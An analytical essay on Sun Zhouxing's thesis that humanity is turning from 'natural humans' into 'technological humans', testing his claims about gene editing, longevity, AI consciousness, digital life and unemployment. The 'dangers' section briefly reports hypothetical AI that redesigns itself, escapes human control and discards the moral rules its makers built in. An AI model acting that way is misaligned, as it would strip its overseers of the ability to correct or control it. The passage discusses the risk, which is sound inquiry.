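# Sun Zhouxing on the end of the natural human and the rise of the technological human

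## What Sun Zhouxing claims and where the claim comes from

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher at Zhejiang University, known in China mainly for translating and editing Heidegger and Nietzsche. Since the late 2010s he has argued that humanity is changing from the "natural human" (自然人类) into the "technological human" (技术人类). "Natural human" refers to people as birth and nature formed them, together with the civilization they have built over about 2,500 years. "Technological human" refers to the humanity that follows, whose body and mind technology has reshaped. Sun has presented much of the thesis to the public in lectures and interviews, and his wording varies among them.

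Sun was a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai in 2019, when he published the earliest statement discussed here. By July 2026 he was director of the Zhejiang University library and head of the university's institute for future philosophy, according to Sun, Li and Wang (孙, 李, 王, 2026), in *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* ("What is AI's last remainder?"), a newspaper item on one of his lectures. He is chief editor of a 30-volume Chinese edition of Heidegger and a 14-volume edition of Nietzsche. Su (苏, 2026), in *来自哲学与艺术的思考* ("Reflections from philosophy and art"), a profile and interview in the business outlet Yicai, adds that Chinese readers of either philosopher can hardly avoid his translations. In recent years Sun has promoted "future philosophy" (未来哲学), a programme based on the view that traditional metaphysics has ended and that philosophy has to start again from technology, digital life and the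 Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity marks the Earth's strata. In 2018 he and Tang Chunshan, chairman of a biomedical incubator in Shanghai, opened an art space inside the incubator and named it 本有, Sun's translation of Heidegger's term *Ereignis*, often rendered in English as "event" or "appropriation".

### The two humanities

Sun explained at some length what he means by natural humans in an interview with the media outlet Yitiao (一条). The web portal Sina (新浪网) reprinted it in July 2026 as *【大咖观点】浙大教授孙周兴：人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？* (roughly, "Is a future in which AI replaces humans still far off?"). The interview is older, probably from 2024, since the interviewer treats ChatGPT, Midjourney and Sora as the latest marvels. Sun says in it that the new technologies threaten natural humans with annihilation and have already weakened the system of values that natural humans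 created over the past 2,500 years.

Biologically modern people have existed for far longer than 2,500 years, so the figure is the age of a culture, not of the species. Sun says the natural humans of this culture believed in a single, absolute truth, which he calls a fabrication and blames mainly on traditional philosophy and religion. They also had their own habits of perception, number system, logic and sense of time. Their art relied on "small data", meaning that a painter who knew of only a few predecessors could honestly believe that a work was original.

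The term therefore covers both a kind of body and a kind of inheritance, and one can change without the other. Sun was talking about the kind of creature a person is when he told Su in November 2026 that they were both natural people (自然人). He said they could empathize with each other and so judge each other fairly, whereas neither might have any standing to judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful. In the same conversation he complained that Chinese art teaching was mostly stuck at the stage of natural-human manual imitation, with too much sketching and copying. That stage is a way of working that a school could leave behind by changing its timetable. The meaning of Sun's claim that the natural human is ending depends on which of the two he has in mind.

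The successor is harder to identify. One candidate is the person altered by technology, which is the plain sense of the earliest statement. In *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* ("Marx's critique of technology and the future society"), Sun (孙, 2019) writes that technology works on the human body and mind and produces "a new human form" along with a new kind of civilization.

In the Sina interview, Sun uses the phrase "new humans" (新人类), and the alteration he describes is much milder. New humans combine embodied existence (具身存在), which is life through a natural body and its senses, with digital existence (数字存在), which is life carried on through data and networks. This doesn't require an implant or an edited genome. Sun describes the mobile phone as already an important part of our bodies, and AI as a system of computation and algorithms that people entered long ago through their phones and computers. By that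 standard, most people with a phone have already partly become new humans.

Yet in the same interview he also reports a fear among scholars that robots will wipe out natural humans, in which case machines would succeed us. Machines are even more prominent in November 2026, when Sun told Su that AI was overtaking humans in body as well as in intellect, and that its capacity for variation and accident made it, in that respect, a "living body" (活体). In this picture, humans remain natural and machines overtake them, rather than humans themselves changing into something else.

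In most of these statements, Sun seems to use "technological humans" to mean altered people living in a civilization whose common medium is computation. On this reading, machines cause the alteration but are not themselves the new humanity, though he sometimes treats them as rivals. He does not hold to this view consistently. Whether machines change people or replace them matters, because only people who are changed can carry something over from their old lives.

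### From Marx to the rock strata

The 2019 article is about Marx, and it presents the thesis more hopefully than the later interviews do. Sun describes Marx as a pioneer of the modern philosophy of technology. Marx's attack on capitalist society centres on "alienated labour", meaning work whose product and purpose belong to someone other than the worker, and Sun holds that this attack is closely connected to a critique of technology. He argues that AI and biotechnology, the core of modern technology, are speeding up a "double technologization" of the human body and mind, which he also calls denaturalization (非自然化). He predicts that this will produce the new human form and the new civilization in the not too distant future, and that this civilization may come close to Marx's ideal society.

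Sun firmly predicts the changes to body and mind but presents the change to society only as a possibility. He is right to separate them, because Marx's ideal depended on who owns and controls production, and a population with edited genes and artificial assistance could live under almost any system of ownership and control. Seven years later, Sun told Su that the loss of manual work to machines could count as a kind of liberation, since writing and painting are tiring, but he was still asking how society should redistribute its wealth and who would support people without jobs. He still held the Marxian hope in that exchange, though he now treated it as a task for governments rather than something the technology might bring about.

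In November 2020 the Commercial Press published *The Philosophy of the Anthropocene* (《人类世的哲学》), a book of about 200,000 characters that Sun compiled from talks he had given around the country. He selected and revised the text during the pandemic. The reporter Jiang (姜) summarized the argument for the magazine *Xinmin Weekly* in *技术与未来是一道哲学难题* ("Technology and the future are a philosophical puzzle"), and the account below follows that summary.

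Sun begins with the geologists' vocabulary. A period (纪) is a longer unit than an epoch (世), and some writers confuse the two. We live in the Quaternary period, which geologists divide into the Pleistocene and the Holocene, the Holocene having begun 11,700 years ago at the end of the last glaciation. In 1922 the geologist Aleksei Pavlov proposed that the time since humans appeared should have a name of its own. Sun lists six signs that such an epoch has begun:

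- radioactive elements in the strata, from nuclear explosions, power stations and leaking waste;
- carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels;
- concrete, plastic and aluminium in enormous quantities;
- the industrial remaking of the Earth's surface;
- raised nitrogen levels from fertilizer;
- the greenhouse effect.

The list is imprecise as geology. It includes both carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect, though one causes the other, and a warmer atmosphere is not itself a rock layer. In 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences also rejected the proposal to make the Anthropocene a formal epoch. These problems do not weaken Sun's argument much, because it does not depend on the name. According to Jiang, he holds that "technology and the future" has become an urgent question whether we live in the Holocene or the Anthropocene.

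Sun gets from a claim about strata to a claim about human nature through an analogy with money, which he takes from the German sociologist Georg Simmel. Gold coin stood in for goods, paper notes then stood in for gold, and online payment and virtual currencies now stand in for paper. At each step a sign replaces the thing itself, and in the process money turns every value into a quantity. Sun asks whether human beings will be the next thing to become virtual. He also cites Henry Kissinger's essay on how the Enlightenment ends, which warned that AI might have unintended results, reach its goals without being able to explain its reasoning, and change human thought and values while pursuing those goals. Sun needs the last warning for his argument because it concerns technology's effects on people rather than on the landscape.

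Plastic and fallout in sediment show that human technology can alter the outer world on a planetary scale, but not that it alters the people who use it. The history of money shows at most that a pattern of substitution has recurred in one institution. Sun needs separate evidence about bodies and minds, and the case for the technological human depends on it far more than on the Anthropocene.

Still, others take the same step as Sun. Álvarez Yagüez (2023), in *Antropoceno y filosofía*, treats the Anthropocene as the diagnosis of an age as well as the name of a geological one. On this view, any way out requires confronting modern humanism, at a time when both the human being and the philosophical idea of it are in question. *Delusions about the human in the Anthropocene* takes the opposing view that natural scientists can sensibly discuss one species' impact on its environment, but that in philosophy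 and politics the words "human" and "nature" are too general and ambiguous, and serve ideology more than description. This objection applies to Sun's term "natural human", which covers all the traditions of the past 2,500 years, although a faith in one absolute truth describes some of them much better than others.

Sun's thesis is clearest in a remark about immortality in Jiang's summary. If humans used AI to escape death, Sun says, that would amount to humanity having died out. Mortality is therefore part of what makes someone human in his sense, and a person can survive a change that ends the species as he understands it. This partly explains why he moves so easily between discussing altered people and discussing extinction, since past a certain point he regards them as the same event. Carrying a phone clearly falls short of that point and having an undying mind clearly passes it, while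 edited genes and brain implants fall somewhere between.

### What comes from Nietzsche and Heidegger

Nietzsche's Zarathustra comes down from the mountain to teach the overman, who is to surpass humanity and create new values. When the crowd is unmoved, he describes the comfortable, incurious last man instead, hoping to disgust them. *超人的影子？* ("The overman's shadow?"), a 2020 essay in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报), says that once God is dead, only these two paths are open. To show how Chinese readers first used the pair, it cites Li Shicen, who in 1931 recommended the overman as a cure for a nation too listless and fond of ease. Scholars have given the last man little attention by comparison.

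Sun's thesis has the same outline as Nietzsche's, in which an old order of value has collapsed and humanity in its present form cannot be final. His explicit borrowing in the Sina interview is narrower. He predicts that humanity's natural powers will keep declining into what Nietzsche called "decadence", while digital existence opens up alongside. His charge that philosophy and religion invented absolute truth also comes from Nietzsche. Sun told Su that people will need new spiritual supports for an "age of long life and boredom" (长生无聊时代), which somewhat recalls Nietzsche's last man. The technological human is less like the overman, who emerges through self-overcoming, because it comes from laboratories and software and may not have overcome anything.

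Sun takes the idea of technology as destiny from Heidegger. Heidegger thought that modern technology is a way in which the whole world appears as a stock of resources to be ordered and used, and that no individual or government chose it. In the Sina interview, Sun says that no force is left that can resist technology and that it has become humanity's "given fate" (既定命运). This is a stronger claim than Heidegger's, who denied that destiny in his sense was a compulsion and looked for a free relation to technology from within it. Sun himself allowed for a choice in November 2026, when he told Su that AI would surpass humans in every respect unless we decided to stop it.

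The attitude Sun recommends toward this fate is also Heideggerian. He calls it relaxing, or "let be" in English, which is close to Heidegger's *Gelassenheit*, a composure with which people use technical devices without being ruled by them. Sun's programme of future philosophy starts from Heidegger's announcement that the spread of technology over the whole planet had brought philosophy to its end. Hui (2020) starts from the same announcement in *For a Planetary Thinking* and concludes that the task of reflecting on philosophy's future remains. Sun likewise declares metaphysics finished and sets about rebuilding philosophy around technology.

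### Transhumanism and posthumanism

English-speaking readers are likely to classify Sun as a transhumanist or a posthumanist, two positions that Hu (2023) contrasts in *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化* ("Transhumans, posthumans and the possible alienation of the human"). Transhumanists want to improve people's natural characteristics by biological, technical and cognitive means, and to overcome ageing and involuntary suffering. Hu regards transhumanism as an heir of humanism because transhumanists seek to enlarge human life without limit. Posthumanists reject the idea that humans are the centre of things. The more radical among them define a mind by how it processes information, whatever the body looks like, and so see no meaningful line between a person and an intelligent machine or another animal.

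Sun shares the transhumanists' forecast but very little of their enthusiasm. If AI abolished death, a transhumanist would celebrate, but Sun would call it extinction. He told the Sina interviewer that gene editing might bring long life but might also contaminate the human gene pool beyond control, and he wondered aloud whether he was for or against it. The 2019 article comes closest to transhumanism because it expects something good from denaturalization, but that good is a just society, and enhanced individuals are at most a means to it.

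Sun's relation to posthumanism is closer and more awkward. He agrees that the humanist picture of truth is outdated. He also told Su that AI has the capacity for self-awareness if self-awareness means feedback on one's own behaviour, which is very nearly the posthumanist definition of a mind. But he still distinguishes people from machines and defends natural humans, which a thoroughgoing posthumanist would see no need to do. In his summer 2026 lecture he drew on the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's notion of Gödelian information, the continuous, biochemical information in living bodies that is said to resist digitization. Sun and colleagues record that he praised it as the most favourable defence of natural humans to have come from science.

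Some Chinese philosophers reject the forecast itself. Wei and Ma (魏, 马), in *技术现象学视域下赛博格生存的考察* ("An investigation of cyborg survival from the perspective of technological phenomenology"), argue that the posthuman era has not arrived. They accept that internet platforms and then mobile devices have made a cyborg way of life ordinary, and that people and technology are becoming more deeply entangled, but they deny that this has yet changed the basic form of human existence in everyday life. Sun's milder definition, on which the phone is already part of the body, is the most vulnerable to this criticism.

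## How technology is said to remake body and mind

In later interviews, Sun adds the growth of a digital existence to the double technologization described in the 2019 article on Marx. He says much more about minds and media than about bodies, and his evidence is thinnest for the claim that technology remakes the body.

### The body

In the Sina interview, Sun described gene editing and brain-computer interfaces as technologies on their way. He was more specific about the decline of natural powers in November 2026, when he told Su that people immersed in a virtual world are losing the use of their hands and that their hands are getting shorter.

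When doctors edit genes in the cells of a patient's body, the change normally ends with that patient. An edit to an early embryo can reach every cell, including the future eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. Sun's worry about the gene pool depends on edits being inherited, since only inherited edits could change humanity as a population. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and since 2021 implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China in serious cases.

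In *前沿生命医学探索必须有伦理刹车* ("Frontier medicine must have an ethical brake"), a commentary in *China Science Daily*, Qi (齐, 2026) discusses a gene-editing case that drew attention in China in the summer of 2026. *Science* and Retraction Watch had jointly investigated the death of a six-year-old girl who had received an experimental base-editing treatment, which rewrites single letters of DNA, at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai. Doctors had traced her developmental disorder to a mutation in the CHD3 gene. One death does not settle what base editing can do, but even this attempt to treat a single sick child was still an experiment.

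The figures on longer life are much firmer, though they do not clearly favour Sun. Ji (纪, 2026), in *让一部分人先活到159岁，一场寿命革命已经开始？* ("Has a lifespan revolution begun?"), an opinion piece in Yicai, puts average life expectancy worldwide at about 32 years around 1900 and above 73 in 2023. In China it rose from about 35 in 1949 to 79 in 2024. The maximum lifespan has barely changed, and nobody with a documented age has outlived Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 aged 122. Ji argues that clean water, sewers, vaccines, antibiotics and safer childbirth prevented early deaths but did not affect ageing itself. Sun could count these measures as technologization, but that would mean the process was well under way before the first computer was built. Otherwise, his argument needs treatments that act on ageing.

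Such treatments have only just reached people. In June 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced the first human use of ER-100, a gene therapy meant to return old cells to a younger state. Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) explains in *基因疗法首次进入人体临床试验，理性看待“逆转衰老”热潮* ("A sober look at the craze for reversing ageing") that the therapy uses three of the four proteins that the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Leaving out the fourth is meant to lower the risk of cancer, and researchers hope that cells will become younger without losing their identity. The first patients have glaucoma, and the trial mainly tests safety. Experiments in mice suggest that the method might restore the optic nerve and even lengthen life. But Zhang cites the longevity researcher Andrew Steele, who says that no treatment aimed directly at ageing has yet been proved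 to extend human life.

Sun could use Ji's point that people once accepted ageing as inevitable, whereas researchers now divide it into processes they can measure separately. A 2025 study in *Nature Aging* used blood proteins from 43,616 people in Britain to estimate separate ages for ten organs, and found that a person's heart, brain and kidneys may age at different rates. Lifespan is now treated as an engineering problem, though it remains unsolved. This change in how people regard the body fits Sun's remarks about quantification better than his claim about a new bodily form.

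Sun expects brain-computer interfaces to force a new definition of both teaching and learning. Zhang and Chen (张, 陈, 2026), in *从具身到离身* ("From embodied to disembodied"), an article on criminal law, report that in July 2025 seven Chinese state bodies set targets of breakthroughs in the technology's key techniques by 2027 and a secure industry by 2030. They add that use is moving from medical restoration to enhancement. The targets show only what the government wants, however, and the best-known implants read signals out of the brain so that people with paralysis can move a cursor or a robotic arm. The teaching Sun expects would require sending knowledge into a healthy brain. Cochlear implants do send signals inward, but they deliver sound, and the wearer still has to learn what the sounds mean.

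The decline of natural powers is mostly a forecast. Sun's remark about shorter hands presumably refers to dexterity. Taken literally, it is wrong, since typing does not shrink adult bones and children don't inherit a parent's loss of skill. He also told Su that a revival of handcraft might come within five to ten years, which assumes that people can regain lost dexterity. Wei and Ma offer a more careful account, in which technology works like a prosthesis, so that some human capacities weaken as others grow. A smart home, for example, saves its residents from moving about and from planning their own day. Wei and Ma cite philosophers such as Bernard Stiegler in support, but offer no measurements of bodies.

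### The mind

In the Sina interview, Sun warns against picturing AI as a humanoid robot, because he thinks anyone with a phone is already inside the system. He says phones take up about a third of daily life and have become the main way people learn. As an example, he describes one of his own courses, which roughly a thousand students took in a lecture room over seven or eight years. After he put it online, about 50,000 enrolled each year for four years, and he stopped teaching it in person. He also cites survey data showing that more than a tenth of university students read no printed book in a year.

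These figures measure how people get knowledge. A student watching Sun on a phone is still following a person's argument, and one who opens no printed book may read for hours on a screen. The course also did not need AI in the usual sense, since a recording and a website would have been enough. Sun defines AI broadly enough to include all of this, which makes it hard to say what AI in particular has done to anyone's mind.

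In November 2026 Sun turned from the minds of users to the question of AI consciousness. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. Sun told Su that the professionals present took AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game for a blunder, and that nobody in the history of Go had tried it before. The move later turned out to have helped AlphaGo win the game. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, used it in a lecture to argue that one cannot deny AI creativity and intuition. Sun goes further and says that nobody who denies AI consciousness can explain the move.

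AlphaGo's choice of move 37 can be explained without consciousness. The program had one neural network that proposed plausible moves and another that estimated the chance of winning from a given position, and it used both to search through possible continuations. DeepMind had trained it on human games and then on games it played against itself. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing move 37 at about one in 10,000, but its search still favoured the move. This doesn't prove that AlphaGo lacked consciousness, but it removes the reason Sun gives for thinking it was conscious.

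Hinton's narrower point holds. Su notes that on the day of the interview, mathematicians at Anthropic announced that they and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Machines can produce original work of the highest order, but it does not follow that they are aware of producing it.

Sun's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on a grid of cells, each either live or dead, and every cell follows the same rules at each step:

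- a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive;
- a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive;
- every other cell is dead at the next step.

These rules produce patterns that crawl across the grid, patterns that emit other patterns, and even a working computer. Sun concludes that algorithms may be able to create life. The game does show that simple rules can have results their inventor did not foresee. But it fits poorly with his reason for calling AI a "living body", its capacity for variation and accident, because nothing in Conway's game happens by accident. The same starting grid always produces the same history, even if that history surprises the person watching.

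Sun tells his interviewer that "I know that I am looking at you" shows self-awareness because the speaker grasps the act of looking, while "I am looking at you" does not. He then defines self-awareness as feedback, and argues that AI meets this definition because it can take in feedback and teach itself.

His definition requires much less than his example does. Feedback means only that the result of an action affects the next action. Norbert Wiener made it a central idea of *Cybernetics* (1948), which Sun names in the same conversation as one of the two founding texts of digital civilization. A thermostat has feedback because it heats the room, detects the warmth it has produced and switches off, but it does not know that it is heating a room. To know that I am looking at you, I need some representation of myself as the one looking. Philosophers who defend higher-order theories of consciousness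 require something of this kind, a mental state about another of one's own mental states. Their critics reply that even this might occur without any experience.

Feedback is therefore not enough to make a system self-aware, since a thermostat has it too. A system that tracks its own reasoning, notices a mistake and reports how confident it is comes much closer, and Sun would have a better case if he argued from such abilities. Wei and Ma argue that present AI is not a full subject because it runs on instructions and serves human purposes, not its own. That objection is weaker than when they submitted their article in May 2025, because AI systems now need less instruction, though a system can work unsupervised for days and still have been given its goal by someone else. Sun is tentative, and admits to Su that he has not thought the matter through.

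Sun's thesis about the technological human doesn't depend on whether AI thinks. A tool can change how people think without thinking itself, as written numerals did for arithmetic. Go offers a small example. Since AlphaGo, professionals have taken up moves that their teachers discouraged, such as invading a corner very early in the game, because Go programs rate them highly. This change in experts' judgement is the kind of evidence Sun's thesis needs, and an argument about the program's inner life can't provide it.

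### From money to virtual people

Whether people will become virtual next, as Sun asks in Jiang's summary of the 2020 book, depends on how far they resemble money.

Paper could replace coin, and electronic entries could replace paper, because money is a claim that other people accept. A shopkeeper who takes a banknote does not need the gold as long as the next person will take the note. For a long time, holders could exchange notes for metal at a bank. In 1971 the United States stopped converting dollars into gold even for foreign governments, and people could still buy things with dollars. The gold backing could disappear because nobody who took a note had wanted the gold for its own sake.

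People have been partly virtualized in a similar way. A bank deals with a customer's record, a hospital with a patient's file, and a colleague with an image on a screen. Each still corresponds to a living person who can appear physically, much as banknotes were once backed by gold. If people were fully virtualized, the record would continue without a living person.

Zhang and Chen ask how criminal law should deal with that possibility. They hold that a "digital immortal" (数字永生体) continues the personality of the original biological person and has intentions it can carry out, so its acts could legally count as conduct. Wei and Ma look at the services that already simulate the dead and find them much closer to a system for looking things up. Users cannot touch the figure on the screen, and the conversation turns mechanical when it calls for a white lie or a tactful way out. Better models can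 improve the conversation, but they can't make people interchangeable in the way that banknotes of the same value are. If a company made two digital copies of a dead woman, they would diverge from the first minute, and her family could reasonably doubt that either was her.

Sun expects the living to exist both physically and digitally, and he doubts that anyone can leave the digital half. In the Sina interview, the interviewer asks whether AI will trap people in something like *The Truman Show*, the film about a man whose home town is a television set. Sun answers that Truman eventually walked out, but natural humans probably cannot, because digital existence has broken away from their habits of perception and has its own number system, logic and sense of time. He says that anyone who applies the old rules to it will no longer know what is true. This is plausible, since it can be hard to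 tell by eye whether a video is real. His claim about numbers and time is weaker, because computers calculate in binary but the people who use them still count in tens and read ordinary clocks.

### How much time online?

Sun supports the idea of a digital existence with two figures, for which he names no source. He told Su that human beings spent 0.01% of their time online in 1981, his second year at university, and over 60% by 2024.

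Sixty per cent of a full day is more than fourteen hours, and sixty per cent of sixteen waking hours is over nine and a half. Some office workers may reach the lower figure, but the average for all of humanity, including infants and people with no connection, can't be that high. Sun also estimates that phones occupy a third of daily life, which is eight hours of a full day or a little over five waking hours. That estimate covers only phones, so the two figures do not strictly contradict each other, but the gap is wide for claims made within a few years of each other.

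The 60% looks much more like a share of people. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the world's population used the internet. Sun may have mistaken a share of people for a share of hours, but this can't be confirmed without his source. The 1981 figure is too high on either reading. It would mean nearly nine seconds a day for every person alive, or about 450,000 users among the world's 4.5 billion people, when the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, linked just over 200 computers.

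The correction doesn't change the direction of the trend, since almost nobody was online in 1981 and most people are now. But it matters to the idea of a double existence, because someone who spends a quarter of the waking day online still leads a mostly embodied life with a large digital part, while at 60% life is mostly digital. Sun similarly says that writing once had about 85% of the weight among traditional media and has been losing ground to sound and image, though it is unclear how this weight would be measured. His observation that text, sound and image have all become digital, and so in a sense a single medium, doesn't depend on the percentage.

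### Has everyday existence changed?

Wei and Ma accept that people live through their devices, so counting hours online would not settle the dispute with them. They add the term "keeping in mind" (挂念) to Heidegger's account of how people use and inspect equipment, arguing that people now keep the smartphone in mind when they are not touching it. They see a third stage beginning after internet platforms and smartphones, an early form of partnership in which a person prompts a language model and becomes one component of a larger system.

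They deny that this amounts to a new era, for two reasons. The first is that the newer technologies have not produced a system of their own to replace the one based on the phone. They cite the Rabbit R1, an AI gadget released in 2024 that in their view did little a phone's voice assistant could not, and the driverless taxis in Beijing and Wuhan, which met complaints about safety and privacy and boycotts by taxi drivers. The second, philosophical reason is that virtual space remains a place where people think, not one where they act and live, since the body stays in the room even when a headset absorbs someone's attention.

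The product examples are weak, because a disappointing gadget from 2024 is little evidence of what people will carry in 2030. The point about the body is stronger, because a person who spends all day in a virtual city still eats, sleeps and falls ill in the physical world, and better headsets would not change that.

Wei and Ma do not name Sun in their text or references. They criticize scholars who announce that the posthuman era has already arrived, and they object mainly to the word "era", which implies a finished state. Sun usually describes a change still under way, so part of the criticism does not apply to him. He could also cite their own conclusion against them, since they write that people have completed the change from a "natural subject" (自然主体) to a "digital subject" (数字主体) and are becoming posthuman at an increasing pace, which is close to what he says about new humans. He could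 add that he sees the continuing dominance of the phone as evidence of a new era, while they see it as evidence against one.

This reply works for the milder version of his thesis, that new humans are people who live partly through data. It does not support his stronger claim, that digital existence has a logic and a sense of time cut off from those of natural humans, because this is the break in existence that Wei and Ma cannot find. Sun would have to show this break in how people live, but his examples are mostly old activities, such as attending a lecture or paying a bill, that have moved to a new medium.

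Yu (于, 2026), in *数字媒介的技术演进与生存论考察* ("An existentialist inquiry into the technological evolution of digital media"), comes closer to Sun's view. Yu argues that digital media have developed from a tool into a "second nature", extending what people perceive and becoming part of how they think. This phrase suits the evidence better than "technological human" because a second nature, though it can be as hard to shed as a first, is acquired by habit, and each child has to acquire it again. Yu also still expects technical enhancement to serve human experience.

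## How soon, how inevitable, and at what cost

Sun rarely says when the technological human will arrive, and most of the dates he mentions come from other people. His main forecasts, in order, are these:

| Date | Forecast | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | A new human form and civilization in the not too distant future | Sun's |
| November 2020 | AI is still "weak" and far from "strong" | Sun's, in Jiang's summary of his book |
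| November 2020 | Robots will end humanity within a hundred years | The physicist Stephen Hawking's, as cited in the same summary |
| About 2024 | Robots will end humanity around 2100 | Hawking's, as Sun cites him in the Sina interview |
| About 2024 | AI will take over 80% of work, at an unknown date | An unnamed source's, though Sun adds that the day is certain to come |
| November 2026 | AI will surpass humans in every respect unless people decide to stop it | Sun's, to Su |
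| November 2026 | A revival of handcraft may come within five to ten years | Sun's, to Su |

Only the last forecast is both Sun's own and specific about the number of years, and it is about craft. The 2019 forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a phone counts as part of the body, the forecast had already come true when Sun made it. If the new human form requires an undying mind, no amount of waiting would disprove it.

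Sun's 2020 judgement that AI was "far from strong" was a common one. Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, also thought that the AI of the time was weak. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the era of artificial intelligence"), Han (韩, 2019) distinguishes weak AI, which pursues aims that people set for it, from strong AI, which could set its own aims and do any intellectual work a person can. Six years after the book, Sun was telling Su that machines were overtaking people in body and intellect, so the earlier judgement had been a poor guide to how quickly AI would advance.

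The 80% figure has no source, but the interviewer cites a McKinsey report from "last year" on how much work AI could automate. This matches a report from June 2023, which supports dating the interview to 2024. McKinsey estimated that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060, a time range Sun doesn't give. The interviewer speaks of half of all jobs, but McKinsey counted activities, and most jobs combine many of them.

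Hawking is a weak authority for the year 2100. In *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, Price (2017) reports Hawking's view that AI able to improve and copy itself would eventually replace humans, but mentions no year. In a video speech to a Beijing conference that spring, published in Chinese as *霍金最新演讲* ("Hawking's latest speech"), Hawking (2017) said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that "we do not yet know which". The hundred years may come from a London conference in 2015, where he said that computers would overtake humans within the next century and that people had to make sure the computers' goals matched their own. If so, someone has dropped the warning and turned his forecast that computers would overtake humans into one of extinction.

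### Inevitable unless stopped

Sun's claim that no force can resist technology is in tension with his advice to ordinary people. In the Sina interview, he grants that most of them only receive and use what others make. He says technology now seems to run by itself, and when he asks whether Elon Musk, Jensen Huang or Bill Gates is pushing it, he answers yes and no. Yet he also holds that everyone has a duty to speak up about technology and, as a citizen, to join in discussing its consequences, because anyone with a phone can quickly learn of the latest advance and respond to it.

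The two positions are compatible if speaking up can change the consequences of technology without stopping it. Citizens might win a fairer tax system or a ban on some use of AI while machines kept improving. But Sun's proviso of November 2026, "unless we decide to stop it", implies that stopping is possible too. His forecast then describes only what happens if people carry on as they are, and the proviso contradicts the earlier claim about fate if "we" are able to decide.

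One way to reconcile them is to read "no force" as "no single force." A company that stops developing AI loses ground to its competitors, and a government that stops may fear its rivals, so each can believe it has no choice even though they could all stop together. Public discussion would then matter because it might lead to a joint decision to stop. Sun does not say this, and he doesn't tell Su who "we" are. But it is the best version of his view, and it makes AI's superiority likely rather than inevitable.

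Laws that do restrain technology are also a problem for the stronger version. China's criminal penalty for implanting edited embryos is one example, although it cannot bind a clinic abroad. Restraining AI is harder because so many firms and states expect to profit from it. This is a reason for pessimism, but people who mistake difficulty for impossibility will not try to restrain it, and the forecast will then come true partly because they believed it.

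### The dangers

Sun contrasts the public's fear of losing work with scholars' fear of dangers that nobody can predict or control. He doesn't describe how people would lose control, but Hawking did. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, an AI expert's reply to Hawking, quotes his warning that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while humans were limited by slow biological evolution. The reply calls Hawking both wrong and right, and denies that people will ever be "silicon slaves". Han adds that a machine able to copy itself could presumably also rewrite its own program and discard any moral rules its makers had put there.

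In 2019, Han offered the reassurance that people had always decided the direction of AI and had always been its final designers. That is less reassuring now. Su mentions the announcement by Anthropic's mathematicians that they had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude, and a system capable of that could plausibly help design its successor. Han's other point, that an artificial agent could not supply all its own needs and would have to cooperate with others, holds up better. It would still need power stations and chip factories, which people run for now. But this dependence gives people bargaining power only while they notice what is happening and can act together.

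Gene editing could contaminate the whole species' gene pool, as Sun fears, only after a very large number of edited births. Each child of a person with one edited copy of a gene has an even chance of inheriting it, so an edit does not tend to become more common unless it helps people survive or reproduce. If a thousand edited babies joined a population of eight billion, about one person in eight million would carry an edit, and the share would stay near that level for generations. The harm a mistake would do to particular families long before edits became widespread is reason enough for caution.

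Sun is more specific about unemployment. He told the Sina interviewer that repetitive jobs would go first, along with jobs that mainly involve calculating and weighing things up, such as accountancy, valuation and programming. He expects teaching to shrink as well. His main example is China's two or three million bank tellers, whose work disappears as money becomes electronic. By November 2026 he was rejecting the usual reassurance that every industrial revolution has created new jobs. He argues that this replacement is more complete than those brought by steam and electricity. The statement that mass unemployment is unavoidable is Su's paraphrase, but it follows closely from what Sun says.

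His argument has some force. When machines replaced muscle, people moved into work that needed judgement and speech, and it is unclear where they would move if machines could do that work too. But machines can be slow to replace workers. In the United States, the number of bank tellers kept rising for decades after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number fell only once customers could bank by phone.

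Han expected AI to create new occupations as well as destroy old ones, but he thought the new ones would require more knowledge and training, so some people might never qualify. People who lose their jobs to AI may therefore be unable to take the new ones.

Sun gives no date for the prediction, so a low unemployment rate in any one year can't refute it. The rate might also be slow to rise, because employers can stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. This would first affect graduates looking for a first job, who are a small part of the workforce.

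### Losses under obedient machines

Some of the costs Sun describes would arise even if AI never disobeyed anyone. The largest is the weakening of the values that natural humans built up over 2,500 years. Sun can't simply mourn this loss, because he thinks absolute truth was an invention, and he says in the Sina interview that people lived in a kind of *Truman Show* long before AI. He wants them to reflect on the "self-deception" of traditional civilization and adapt to a plural, fragmented world.

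People would miss everyday, shared truth rather than absolute truth. A court needs to know whether a recording is genuine, and two neighbours who disagree about religion still need to agree on whether the bridge is open. This kind of truth never depended on metaphysics, and people can lose it when convincing fakes are easy to make. That is a real loss, and Sun's case would be clearer if he separated it from the end of a philosophical doctrine.

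In teaching, the loss comes with a large gain, since Sun's course reached far more students online than in the lecture room. He also says that nobody is uneducated anymore, because farmers in remote areas keep learning through their phones. He exaggerates, but access to education has become more equal. Teachers are less able to notice when a student stops following a recorded lecture, and Sun's enrolment figures cannot show how much that mattered.

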